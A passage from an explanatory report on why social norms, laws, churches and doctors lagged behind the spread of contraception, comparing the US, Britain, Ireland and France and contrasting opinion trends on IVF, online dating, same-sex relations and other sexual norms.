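| Generation | Chance of pregnancy | Shame instilled | Share having premarital sex |
|---|---|---|---|
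| Mothers | 70% | 4.9 | 31% |
| Daughters, if their parents did not expect better contraception | 30% | 4.9 | 70% |
| Daughters, if their parents did expect it | 30% | 0.9 | 82% |

In the second row, behaviour changes a generation before shame does. Daughters have sex because it has become safer, although they were brought up to feel as ashamed as their mothers. In the third row, the daughters feel little shame, but their mothers still feel the shame they learned as girls. When each generation makes up half of adult women, average shame is 2.9, more than three times what parents now think worth instilling. The average falls further only as the older women die.

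The published model assumes that parents correctly foresee the progress of contraception, as in the third row, so any lag in average opinion must come from older people. The 2008 draft says that stigma will fall after behaviour changes because it is passed down over time. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also show in the draft that better contraception does not always reduce shaming. If it brings many more girls close to having sex, parents may have more reason to shame them. The result that shaming falls therefore depends on a condition on how girls' desire for sex is distributed.

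Some historical evidence supports the parents' motive. An English statute of 1610 prescribed a year in a house of correction for a woman whose illegitimate child might become a cost to the parish. The draft also contrasts two parts of nineteenth-century Scotland. Births outside marriage were much more common in the Lowlands, where young labourers moved from farm to farm, than in the more settled Highlands. A young father in the Lowlands could easily disappear, and his parents faced little stigma or expense. These cases suggest that people enforced the norm more where breaches brought them more stigma or expense, though the two regions surely differed in other ways.

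### What the socialisation model was fitted to

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match the United States around 2000 on four points: how premarital sex varied with girls' education, how much time mothers spent socialising daughters, who married whom, and how strongly girls responded to their peers. They did not estimate the model from a century of data on shame. When they then added the historical improvement in contraception, the model reproduced the rise in premarital sex and in births outside marriage.

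The model shows that better contraception could have produced the change, but it does not test contraception against other causes. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose its equations so that long-run income growth would have no effect on sexual behaviour. The model therefore cannot show that rising incomes were unimportant.

One part of the theory has direct evidence. In a survey that followed American schoolgirls from 1994 to 1996, those who felt less shame about sex were more likely to have sex for the first time between the two interviews. Girls whose shame was one standard deviation lower were about 5 percentage points more likely to do so. A similar difference in how many girls at the school had already had sex went with a 2.5-point difference in that likelihood. The survey suggests that shame still affected behaviour, but two years is too short to show whether better contraception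 had reduced that shame.

The theory also predicts that richer parents will instil more shame, because their daughters have more to lose. Girls from richer families were indeed less likely to have had sex and more likely to say that a pregnancy would upset them. But the study of 86 birth cohorts found that higher-status Americans were more tolerant of premarital sex for much of the twentieth century. Both findings can be true if richer families feared pregnancy more than they condemned sex, but in that case fear of pregnancy is a poor proxy for disapproval of premarital sex.

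Inherited shame fits the slow change in American opinion on premarital sex after the early 1970s, which was mainly generational. It does not fit well with the rapid fall in disapproval just before that or the growth in support for birth control information, because both came mostly from adults changing their answers.

### When a weaker stigma shows in behaviour

In the stigma model that Spolaore and Wacziarg applied to Europe, a norm against birth control can weaken for years before family size changes, because the penalty is the same for each birth a couple avoids. Nakakuni and colleagues compare this with a version in which the penalty rises with the square of the number of births avoided. With the earlier values (a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a natural maximum of eight children), the two versions give these family sizes.

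| Strength of stigma | Same penalty for each birth avoided | Penalty rising with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Only the patterns can be compared between columns, not the strengths. In the second version, every weakening of the norm has some effect, and the largest effect comes when the last of the stigma disappears. Whether a norm can weaken without visible effect therefore depends on the assumed shape of the penalty, which no one has measured.

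The stigma itself can also depend on what other people do. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's full model, households decide whether to adopt the new norm partly by looking at those around them, so places culturally close to the innovator change first. Nakakuni and colleagues also describe a model by the economists Tiloka De Silva and Silvana Tenreyro in which people inherit an idea of the proper family size:

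ideal family size = *φ* × replacement level + (1 − *φ*) × previous generation's family size

The replacement level is about 2.1 children. Suppose the previous generation had six and every couple has the ideal number. If *φ* is 0.2, the next three generations have 5.2, 4.6 and 4.1 children. A campaign for small families that raised *φ* to 0.5 would bring the third generation down to 2.6. De Silva and Tenreyro's model could account for the whole fall in fertility in developing countries between 1960 and 2010 only if such campaigns had changed the norm. This result comes from fitting the model to the data, not from measuring the norm.

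### Thresholds and hidden preferences

A norm can also survive because people are waiting for others to break it first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose one doctor in a town of ten is willing to prescribe the pill to single women whatever the others do. A second will do so once one colleague does, a third once two do, and so on. Eventually all ten prescribe it. But if the second doctor would wait for two colleagues instead of one, the first remains the only one prescribing it. Opinions in the two towns are almost identical, so a survey of average attitudes could not have predicted which town would change.

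In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran added that people often misstate their views in public to avoid the consequences of being honest, which he called preference falsification. Each person who speaks openly makes it a little safer for the next, so a norm with little private support can last for years and then collapse within months. Measured approval would then lag behind private approval, because people tell interviewers the truth only once it feels safe, and part of the apparent lag between use and approval would be survey error.

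Colleran and Mace suggest something similar in Poland, where women talked about contraception outside marriage only with their closest friends and kin. Colleran and Mace think that women could conform to the Church's norm in public, and even promote it, while learning about forbidden methods in private. This would explain how communities with strong religious norms came to have many contraceptive users. This is an interpretation, because the study did not compare what women said in public with what they said in private.

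*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues, tested how large a minority has to be to overturn an established convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of players saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name, earning money if they matched and losing some if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. Most of the other players switched to the new name when confederates made up about 25% of the group or more, but the old name survived when the share was smaller.

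The experiment shows that a committed minority can tip a group well before it becomes a majority, but the 25% threshold does not apply everywhere. The players had no moral view about the name of a face, no one would shun them for switching, and they gained by matching whatever name their partners used. In Munshi and Myaux's model, the threshold can be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the penalty. In the Matlab villages, contraceptive use averaged 27% in 1978 and took another 15 years to reach 55%. Unlike the confederates in the experiment, those users were not campaigning for a new norm, and they faced real sanctions.

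### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about who changes, how fast, and in response to what.

| What to observe | Learning what others accept | Inherited stigma | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose stated approval changes | People in contact with users, at any age | Mainly new generations | Most generations, within a few years |
| Private and public answers before the change | Similar | Similar | Private answers more tolerant |
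| Effect of telling people that others are more tolerant than they thought | Use rises | Little change | Open approval rises |
| Effect of a safer contraceptive, before neighbours start using it | Small | Parents instil less shame | Small |

The rapid fall in American disapproval of premarital sex between 1969 and 1973 could have come from learning or from a new willingness to admit existing views. Only a comparison of private and public answers from before 1969 could separate the two. The slower change afterwards, as younger generations replaced older ones, seems to fit the idea that parents passed on less shame, but schooling or the mass media could also have made younger generations more tolerant.

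Data on contraceptive use alone cannot show whether women in Matlab started because they discovered that others were tolerant, or because others who had been tolerant all along began to say so. Nakakuni and colleagues call for better data on attitudes, social networks and expectations, because many studies detect influence between people without showing how it works. In a decisive study, researchers would interview the same people repeatedly, starting before a practice became common, and ask what they did, what they privately thought of it, what they would say in front of neighbours, and what they believed the neighbours thought.

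## When law, churches and medicine adapted

American law restricted contraception for decades after most couples had begun to use it and most adults wanted married people to have access. Churches and doctors adapted at different times. Anglican bishops gave birth control qualified approval in 1930, several years before Gallup first asked about it, while the Catholic Church still forbids the pill. Rulings and doctrines have exact dates, but the length of each lag depends on whose use or opinion is taken as the starting point.

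### From the Comstock Act to Eisenstadt

American law said almost nothing about contraception before Anthony Comstock's campaign, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Griswold v. Connecticut (1965)*. Comstock objected to companies advertising contraceptives by post and, with wealthy backers from the Young Men's Christian Association, pushed for the law to treat contraceptives as obscene. The federal Comstock Act of 1873 banned the mailing of anything intended to prevent conception. Twenty-four states passed their own versions, and in 1879 Connecticut banned even the use of contraceptives. American families had been shrinking since 1800, so these laws were new restrictions on a spreading practice, rather than old rules that technology had overtaken.

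According to Siegel and Ziegler's *Comstockery* (2024), officials used the Comstock Act to prosecute people who sought or supplied birth control, and especially those who argued in public for free speech or "voluntary motherhood". Critics called this censorship "Comstockery", and enforcement declined as the public turned against it. In a 1936 case about a package of Japanese pessaries, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act could not stop contraceptives that a licensed doctor had ordered.

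State laws survived that ruling. Goldin and Katz report that 30 states still prohibited advertisements for birth control in 1960 and 22 had some general ban on sales. Bailey counted 24 states with sales bans.

Connecticut's campaigners began petitioning the legislature to repeal the state's contraception ban in 1923. They also opened clinics, and after the authorities shut these down, they drove women to other states for contraceptive care. The US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in 1943 because the person appealing had no standing, or right to bring the case. It dismissed another in 1961, noting that the state had not prosecuted anyone under the law in 82 years, and Justice Felix Frankfurter called the statute "dead words".

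Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood league, then set out to get arrested. On 1 November 1961 she opened a clinic in New Haven with Lee Buxton, a Yale gynaecologist. Within a day a local man had complained to the police, and nine days later detectives arrested them. A court fined them $100 each, and they appealed until the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down the law in June 1965. The dissenters thought the law "uncommonly silly" but wanted citizens to persuade their legislators to repeal it, which campaigners in Connecticut had been trying to do for 42 years.

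*Griswold v. Connecticut* protected only married couples' right to use contraception. The clinic in the case had turned away unmarried women, as Planned Parenthood's national guidelines advised. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the Supreme Court extended the right to unmarried people by striking down a Massachusetts law, and in 1974 a federal court overturned a similar law in Wisconsin. Congress had already removed contraceptives from the Comstock Act through a 1970 law.

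The table compares these changes with the earliest poll in which a majority favoured something similar.

| Change in US law | Earliest majority in a poll | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1936: doctors can order contraceptives by post | 1937: clinics for married people (73%) | Unknown |
| 1965: married couples can use contraceptives | 1937: clinics for married people (73%) | At least 28 years |
| 1970: Congress ends the federal mail ban on contraceptives | 1959: information for anyone (72%) | At least 11 years |
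| 1972: unmarried people can obtain contraceptives | 1959: information for anyone (72%) | At least 13 years |

The lags are minimum estimates because majority support may have existed before anyone polled the public. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the 1936 ruling came before or after majority support.

The estimate of a 28-year lag before *Griswold* is fairly secure. The poll and the ruling both concerned married couples, and anyone who wanted government clinics to provide birth control presumably wanted it to be legal. The main doubt is whether opinion in Connecticut matched the national poll.

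The 13-year lag before *Eisenstadt* is much less certain, because the poll asked only about information. Approval of sex before marriage may be a better measure, and by that measure there was hardly any lag. If opinion changed at a steady rate between Gallup's 1969 and 1973 polls, the share of Americans who called premarital sex wrong fell below half during 1972, the year of the ruling.

### Doctors as gatekeepers

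The 1936 ruling gave doctors a legal role in supplying contraceptives, and the pill increased their power because it required a prescription. Doctors were often stricter than the risk of punishment warranted. Goldin and Katz cite a 1974 government report that found no record of a successful prosecution of a doctor for giving contraception to a minor, yet doctors often refused unmarried minors who lacked parental consent. Doctors routinely prescribed the pill a month or two before a wedding so that it would work in time, which meant single women could get it by pretending to be engaged.

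Some doctors and universities moved ahead of the courts. In 1969, three years before *Eisenstadt*, Yale opened one of the first college family planning clinics to serve all students. Eight years earlier, police in the same city had arrested a Yale gynaecologist for helping married women get contraception.

*The Contraceptive Pill in Ireland c.1964–79* (Kelly, 2020) also describes practice in Britain, where doctors and clinics restricted access to contraception without a legal ban. The Family Planning Association's clinics at first served only married or engaged women. The 118 government-funded clinics run by local authorities were stricter and required even married women to have medical grounds. Many general practitioners thought contraception was no part of their job, and those who did provide it usually refused single women, some of whom pretended to be married.

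The Brook clinics began giving unmarried women the pill in 1964. The Family Planning Association allowed its branches to do the same in 1968 and required them to from 1970. The practice took six years to spread from the first clinics that openly served single women to the last branches of the main provider, even though no statute had to be repealed.

### Anglican bishops and the pope

Anglican bishops from around the world meet about once every ten years at the Lambeth Conference. They condemned contraception in 1908 and 1920, but resolved in 1930 that it might be acceptable in some circumstances. Pope Pius XI replied the same year with *Casti Connubii*, an encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine) that denounced birth control. According to *The Billings Ovulation Method and Catholic Women's Health Activism*, many Catholics later expected the Church to relax its position, but Pope Paul VI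 reaffirmed the ban on "artificial" methods in *Humanae Vitae* in 1968.

The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in 1877, so the bishops accepted birth control about 53 years after large numbers of British couples began using it. Their position was closer to public opinion than to practice. In the British survey from around 1960, at most half of the people who had married in the 1920s favoured birth control without qualification. If they had felt the same way when they married, young couples were still divided when the bishops gave their qualified approval.

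American Catholics changed their practice without waiting for the doctrine to change. The historian Leslie Tentler, writing in the Catholic magazine Commonweal in 2018, estimates that just before *Humanae Vitae*, most Catholic couples of childbearing age were using contraceptive methods the Church forbade. By 1970, 78% of married Catholic women aged 20 to 24 were limiting their families by means other than abstinence or the rhythm method, which confines sex to the infertile days of the month.

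Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass called this a revolution in *The Revolution in Birth Control Practices of U.S. Roman Catholics* (1973), which drew on the national fertility surveys. The share of white Catholic couples who had ever used any kind of birth control rose only from 77% to 81% between 1965 and 1970, while the share among Protestants stayed at 87% to 88%. Most Catholics were therefore already trying to limit births in 1965, and the main change was in the methods they were willing to use. Catholic and non-Catholic birth rates had diverged during the baby boom but had nearly converged by the mid-1970s.

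Tentler says lay rejection of the teaching accelerated after the encyclical, especially among the young. The encyclical may not have caused this, because the pill was still spreading and Americans in general were becoming more approving of birth control. It more clearly affected priests, most of whom stopped talking about contraception, as did bishops and even moral theologians. Catholics were also going to confession less often, a decline that had started before 1968 but had a good deal to do with contraception. A couple who used the pill might therefore never hear a priest object, so the doctrine remained without most of the disapproval that makes a rule a social norm.

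The Vatican's Pontifical Council for the Family restated in 1997 that the Church had always taught "the intrinsic evil of contraception", as Religion News Service reports. The political scientist Burge reports in *Is Catholic teaching on birth control driving people from the pews?* that 68% of Catholics, 74% of evangelicals and 81% of mainline Protestants in recent American surveys have used the pill. Most Catholics ignore the ban on the pill, but their lower rate of use could mean that it still influences a minority.

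### Ireland's "cycle regulator"

In Ireland, the law backed the Catholic Church's opposition to contraception. In 1929 the state banned books that advocated contraception, and in 1935 it banned the import, sale and advertising of contraceptives. But drug companies could sell the pill as a treatment for irregular periods, and from 1963 they marketed it as a "cycle regulator". A 1967 advertisement in the Irish Medical Association's journal promised "a menstrual cycle as regular as clockwork" and showed a woman's hand with a watch and a wedding ring.

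Syntex, which made more than half of the brands, estimated in 1967 that 12,000 Irish women were taking the pill. Kelly's *Debates on family planning and the contraceptive pill in the Irish magazine Woman's Way* (2020) puts this at about 3% of women aged 16 to 45, compared with about 10% in the United Kingdom. Another company's representative guessed that three-quarters of Irish users took it for "social reasons" rather than for menstrual trouble. In 1979 a family planning campaigner estimated that there were 70,000 users. Neither the companies nor the campaigner were neutral, but if the 1967 and 1979 estimates are roughly right, use grew nearly sixfold before contraception was legal.

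Women passed on the names of sympathetic doctors and told one another what to say to them. They also found sympathetic priests. Kelly quotes a politician's memoir about a Dublin woman who travelled 320 miles every month to confess to a priest in Cork. Doctors refused other women. A 38-year-old with five children and high blood pressure, who feared another miscarriage, said her doctor would not prescribe the pill until he had "got word from Rome". An unmarried woman got the pill for three months "for irregularity", and then the doctor told her to go elsewhere.

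The papal encyclical *Humanae Vitae* reduced access to contraception at at least one hospital. The family planning clinic at Dublin's National Maternity Hospital had been prescribing the pill as a contraceptive in selected cases, although the archbishop of Dublin was a governor of the hospital. Kelly reports that after the encyclical, the hospital's head promised the archbishop that it would comply, and the prescriptions stopped. A private clinic opened in Dublin the following year and avoided the ban on selling contraceptives by asking patients for a "donation".

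The workaround mostly benefited women who had money, lived in Dublin or knew whom to ask. Of about a hundred mothers interviewed in public housing in Cork in the mid-1970s, only one had obtained the pill, and she got it from a Protestant doctor. In 1970, Irish women were having 3.85 children on average, compared with 2.38 in Italy and 2.25 in Belgium. Italy and Belgium were also mainly Catholic, so Church doctrine alone cannot explain the difference.

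In Ireland, the courts acted on contraception before parliament did. Customs officers had seized spermicide that Mary McGee ordered from abroad. She was a mother of four whose doctor had warned her that another pregnancy could endanger her life. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in her case that married couples had a right to import contraceptives for their own use. Parliament did not pass a law until 1979, which allowed contraceptives only on prescription and for "bona fide" family planning. Most people took that to mean for married couples. The health minister, Charles Haughey, called the law "an Irish solution to an Irish problem". A 1985 law let adults buy condoms without a prescription.

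The 1979 act kept doctors in control of access to contraception, as they had been when they prescribed the pill as a cycle regulator. It came 16 years after the pill reached Ireland. Single adults could not legally buy condoms without asking a doctor until 1985, 22 years after the pill arrived. The United States, Britain and Ireland all accepted contraception for married couples first and for unmarried people several years later.

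A French law of 1920 banned the promotion of contraception and the sale of most contraceptives other than condoms. Parliament lifted the ban in 1967. Fertility had begun to fall in some regions before 1830, so people there had been limiting births for at least 90 years when the law passed. Use of the most effective methods kept growing long after the ban ended. *Effectiveness of Family Planning Policies* reports that among sexually active women aged 18 to 44 who were not sterile, pregnant or trying to conceive, the share using the pill or an intrauterine device rose from 35% in 1978 to 62% in 2000.

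### What set the delay?

The lags in these histories range from six years to more than a century, largely because the starting points differ.

| Institution and change | Starting point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| British Family Planning Association requires branches to serve unmarried women, 1970 | Brook clinics serve them, 1964 | 6 |
| Irish parliament legalises contraceptives on prescription, 1979 | Pill sold as a cycle regulator, 1963 | 16 |
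| US Supreme Court protects married couples, 1965 | First poll shows majority support, 1937 | At least 28 |
| Anglican bishops give qualified approval, 1930 | British birth rate starts its sharp fall, 1877 | 53 |
| Catholic Church has not changed its doctrine by 2026 | Most US Catholic couples use forbidden methods, 1968 | At least 58 |
| French parliament lifts its ban, 1967 | Fertility falling in the first French regions, 1830 | At least 137 |

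Averaging the last column would be misleading. The table covers a few countries with conspicuous delays and good records, so it can't be used to tell how common such delays are. Poland, for example, had no ban on contraception, so it has no legal lag to include. Estimating the distribution of lags would require data on every country that had a ban, the same starting point for each, and some allowance for bans still in force.

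One possible cause of delay in these cases is the number of veto points, meaning people or bodies that can each block a change. Connecticut's contraception law survived as long as the legislature declined to repeal it and the courts declined to rule on it. The Catholic Church had a single decisive veto point, Paul VI, who overruled the majority of his own advisory commission. The Anglican bishops decided by vote. The number of veto points does not explain, however, why anyone used them.

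Organised opposition explains more of the delay in Ireland. When the senator Mary Robinson and others tried to liberalise the law in 1971, Archbishop John Charles McQuaid had a letter read out at every Sunday mass in the Dublin diocese, warning that legal contraception would be "a curse upon our country". Parliament still took six years to act after the court ruling of 1973, which gave it a strong legal reason to do so. Church opposition alone does not explain every such delay. In Japan, doctors, midwives and family planners were among those who opposed the pill.

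A third explanation is that people tolerate a bad law if nobody enforces it. Connecticut's law lasted partly because the Supreme Court would not rule on a statute that prosecutors ignored, and Griswold had to provoke an arrest to get a decision. But the law had more effect than Frankfurter thought. It had closed clinics, and Bailey found that wives in states with sales bans were less likely to have taken the pill.

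Workarounds may also have reduced the pressure for reform, because they helped the people with the most influence. A reader of the *Irish Times* pointed out in 1970 that the laws did not seriously interfere with the "better-off and better-informed", who could travel to Belfast or England. Some of those people campaigned anyway. Ruth Riddick, an Irish feminist who could get contraception herself, told Kelly that having to "sneak around and use coded language" was not good enough.

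Non-enforcement explains the Supreme Court's delay in Connecticut well, but it doesn't explain why the legislature refused to repeal the law for four decades. Repealing a law that nobody enforced would have had almost no downside for the state, so at least some legislators must have wanted to keep it or feared voters who did. Opposition to repeal was probably the main reason these laws lasted, though the lack of prosecutions also made them harder to challenge in court.

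### The Comstock Act's return

Congress removed contraceptives from the Comstock Act but kept the ban on mailing anything intended for abortion. The ban seemed not to matter after the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The court overturned *Roe* in June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and opponents of abortion have since argued that the ban makes it a crime to post abortion pills anywhere in the country.

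The Justice Department rejected that reading in December 2022. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the Comstock Act to the Mailing of Prescription Drugs* (2022) that mailing the pills is legal unless the sender intends the recipient to use them unlawfully. The office relied on a long line of court decisions, which it said Congress had accepted. Siegel and Ziegler also reject the broad reading, arguing that even the nineteenth-century judges with the widest view of obscenity protected the doctor-patient relationship. They say Americans never enacted the proposed ban and would not enact it today.

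Supporters of the broad reading reply that courts should apply the words as written. In August 2026 a group founded by former vice president Mike Pence and several anti-abortion organisations wrote to the attorney general, Todd Blanche, asking him to review the department's position. They objected that the Act does not mention the sender's intent and that nobody could ever establish that intent (Moseley-Morris, 2026, *Anti-abortion groups urge attorney general to halt mailing of abortion pills*). Blanche had already promised to review the 2022 opinion.

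The Act is also at issue in court again. In 2023 the FDA stopped requiring patients to collect mifepristone, one of the two drugs normally used in a medical abortion, at an in-person appointment. Louisiana sued, arguing among other things that the change violated the Comstock Act, and a federal appeals court ordered the FDA to restore the requirement. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 14 May 2026, so the pills can still be sent by post while the case continues, as KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* explains. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented, and Thomas wrote in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026) that "it is a criminal offense to ship mifepristone for use in abortions".

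That is one justice's opinion, not a ruling. In September, appeals court judges questioned whether Louisiana had any right to bring the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*, so the courts may never reach the Comstock Act question. Enforcement does not depend on this case, however. The attorney general could adopt the broad reading without a vote in Congress, although prosecutions would certainly be challenged in court.

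Such a change would affect a common practice that has public support. In the first half of 2025, patients obtained more than 162,000 abortions through telehealth, 27% of the American total. Siegel and Ziegler cite a 2024 Ipsos poll in which more than 70% of Americans thought women should be able to get abortion pills from a doctor or clinic, and a majority supported supplying them by post.

Congress never repealed the Act's ban on sending abortion drugs by post, so the government could stop abortion pills from being posted just by reinterpreting the law, if judges accepted the new reading. Congress would have to pass a new law to ban contraceptives from the post again, unless officials classed some of them as abortion drugs, as Irish campaigners against the pill did in the 1970s.

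## Other intimate technologies and practices: IVF, online dating and cases without approval

Couples used contraception widely long before most laws and churches accepted it, but other intimate technologies and practices have followed different patterns. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, had majority support in the United States within days of the first IVF birth. Online dating lost much of its stigma, but Americans now think it is less safe than they did in 2019. Disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in 50 years.

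### IVF: approval before use

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Gallup surveyed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 93% had heard of the birth, 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. When asked about themselves, 53% said they would use IVF if they could not otherwise have a child. Most respondents therefore approved of IVF before almost anyone had used it.

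The question's wording may have raised support for IVF. Interviewers asked whether people opposed it because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let infertile couples have children, which left no obvious answer for someone worried about the baby's health. The wording less easily explains why most people said they would use IVF themselves.

Opinion may also have changed shortly before the poll. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The two polls' questions are too different to measure a change, but people in 1978 had new evidence that IVF could produce a normal baby, which some doctors had doubted.

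In a May 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, according to Catholic Review's *Gallup poll*. Only 49% said the same of destroying embryos created through IVF, which clinics often do when a patient doesn't need them all. So at least 33% accepted IVF but not destroying the embryos. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Support for publicly funding it rose from 70% to 79% over almost the same period.

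IVF probably won approval quickly because it helped couples have children, which most people already approved of. Pollsters described it that way in their questions. The pill, by contrast, made it easier for unmarried women to have sex, at a time when most people condemned sex outside marriage.

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research. Parliament adopted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, 12 years after the first IVF birth. Doctors could offer IVF throughout those years because no British law had banned it, so the Act regulated a practice that was already accepted, whereas American couples had waited 28 years or more for *Griswold* to legalise contraception.

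Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reports that the thirteen members of a US government ethics board judged IVF research ethically acceptable, which opened the way to federal funding. But The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reports that federal money was still not available for this type of research four decades after Louise Brown's birth. Majority support and an official ethical endorsement were not enough to change the funding policy.

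### Online dating: less stigma, more fear

Online dating spread quickly. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, asked national samples of Americans in 2009 and 2017 how they had met their partners. Among heterosexual couples, the share who met online rose from 2% of those who met in 1995 to about 22% in 2009 and 39% in 2017. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013, which had been the most common way since the Second World War. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online, a similar share to 2009. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that same-sex couples adopted online dating earlier because people looking for a rare kind of partner gain most from a large pool.

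In the 2009 data, the share of heterosexual couples who had met online seemed to have levelled off at 22%, and a forecaster could reasonably have taken that as the ceiling. Smartphones then brought a second wave of adoption, with phone apps accounting for at least half of the growth between 2010 and 2017. The forecaster's ceiling would have been too low, whereas the mistake with the pill would have been to assume one that was too high.

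The popular claim that most couples now meet online has weaker support. It comes from a chart that adds two later rounds of the same survey, *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023). The panel had shrunk from 3,510 people to 2,107 and then 1,722 in those rounds, and few of them had met a new partner in the meantime. The pseudonymous blogger nuancepill points out in *Are most couples meeting online now* that the chart's figures of 66% for 2020 and 58% for 2021 rest on fewer than 40 couples. With so few, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. People also had fewer chances to meet in person in those years because of the pandemic. Kuperberg and colleagues, in *Hooking up, dating, and romantic relationship formation in college, 2019–2024*, found that students met partners online more often at the height of the pandemic.

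The blogger prefers a 2022 survey in which 27% of the 210 people who had met their partner three to five years earlier had met through online dating. The figure in the older survey was 39% for roughly the same period, but its definition of "online" also included social media. The share of couples who met online in the late 2010s was probably between 25% and 40%, which is still a large change since 1995.

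The stigma faded at the same time. In *15% of American adults have used online dating sites*, Aaron Smith (2016) reports three Pew Research Center surveys of internet users. The share who agreed that online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44% in 2005 to 59% in 2013 and 62% in 2015. The share who thought people who used dating sites were "desperate" fell from 29% to 21% and then 19%. Even among online daters, 16% agreed in 2015 that people who used dating sites were desperate.

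Personal experience cannot explain most of the 15-point rise in approval. In both 2005 and 2013, only 11% of internet users had ever tried a dating site. But Pew Research Center's *Online Dating & Relationships* (2013) reports that the share of Americans who knew an online dater rose from 31% to 42%. Even if all of these additional people had come to approve of online dating as a result, that would explain only about 11 of the 15 points. The rest must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the media or general familiarity with the internet.

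Rosenfeld told the Stanford News Service (2019) that the stigma of meeting online "seems to have worn off", but fewer Americans have since come to see it as safe. In October 2019, 53% thought dating sites and apps were a safe way to meet people, according to Pew Research Center's *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating*. The share fell to 48% in July 2022, according to Pew's *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field* (2023), and to 41% in a 2024 survey by Cox and Hammond (2025), in *Romantic Recession*. Among women who had never married, the share fell from 58% to 35% in five years. A different organisation ran the 2024 survey, so differences in method could explain some of the last drop, but Pew had already recorded a fall of 5 points.

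Americans' opinion of dating apps had not recovered in the newest poll, from July 2026. It found that 47% viewed the apps unfavourably and 24% were unsure, which leaves about 29% in favour. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Still Don't Care for Dating Apps* (2026) describes these figures as little changed since 2022.

People can think online dating is dangerous without thinking less of those who do it. In 2015, 59% of adults called it a good way to meet people and 58% called it more dangerous than other ways, so at least 17% agreed with both statements. Online dating may have become more respectable and less trusted at the same time. No survey since 2015 seems to have repeated the "desperate" question, so it is unclear whether the stigma has stayed low.

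### Sexual norms that moved and norms that did not

The GSS has asked Americans about several kinds of sex in almost identical words for about 50 years, and the answers have diverged. According to Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022), the share who said same-sex relations were "always wrong" was 73% in 1973 and 76% in 1990, then fell to 59% in 2000, 46% in 2010 and 27% in 2021. In *Sexual morality*, Downey also counts "almost always wrong" answers and finds that the combined share fell almost 50 percentage points in 30 years and has risen slightly since 2020.

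Generational replacement alone cannot explain a change of that size. About half of the adults of 2021 had been too young for the 1990 survey. If none of them had called same-sex relations always wrong and everyone else had stayed at the 1990 average, the figure would still have been about 38%. Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, also finds change within cohorts, though the differences between cohorts are larger.

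The recent reversal looks milder over a longer period. In Gallup's polls, the share who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023 (Gallup, 2026). Downey (2023), in *Backlash of Homophobia*, argued that this was not a lasting reversal, partly because the figure often jumps from year to year. The share has not recovered and stood at 62% in May 2026, but it was a similar 63% in 2017 and 2019 (Gallup, 2025). Approval seems to have stopped growing in the late 2010s, apart from a temporary peak around 2022.

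Nearly all GSS respondents still say extramarital sex is wrong. Downey finds that, after allowing for differences between cohorts, opposition grew between 1972 and 2010 before easing. Opposition to sex between 14- to 16-year-olds is almost as high, though it has fallen by about 15 points since 2005.

Reproductive technologies can also remain unpopular, as cloning has. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, only 27% of Americans said cloning animals was morally acceptable, a record low after many years with little change. Human cloning has been among the least accepted behaviours on Gallup's list since the early 2000s.

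The table compares the speeds of these changes. Positive numbers mean movement towards acceptance.

| Opinion | Period | Change in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF: in favour (1978), morally acceptable (2024) | 1978–2024 | +22 | +0.5 |
| IVF for infertile married couples, Australia | 1981–2001 | +9 | +0.5 |
| Online dating is a good way to meet people | 2005–2015 | +18 | +1.8 |
| Dating sites and apps are safe | 2019–2024 | −12 | −2.4 |
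| Same-sex relations are "always wrong" | 1973–1990 | −3 | −0.2 |
| Same-sex relations are "always wrong" | 1990–2021 | +49 | +1.6 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 2001–2022 | +31 | +1.5 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 2022–2026 | −9 | −2.3 |
| Sex at ages 14 to 16 is wrong | 2005–2024 | About +15 | +0.8 |
| Extramarital sex is wrong | 1973–2024 | About 0 | About 0 |
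| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 2021–2026 | −8 | −1.6 |
| Cloning animals is morally acceptable | 2025–2026 | −6 to −9 | −6 to −9 |

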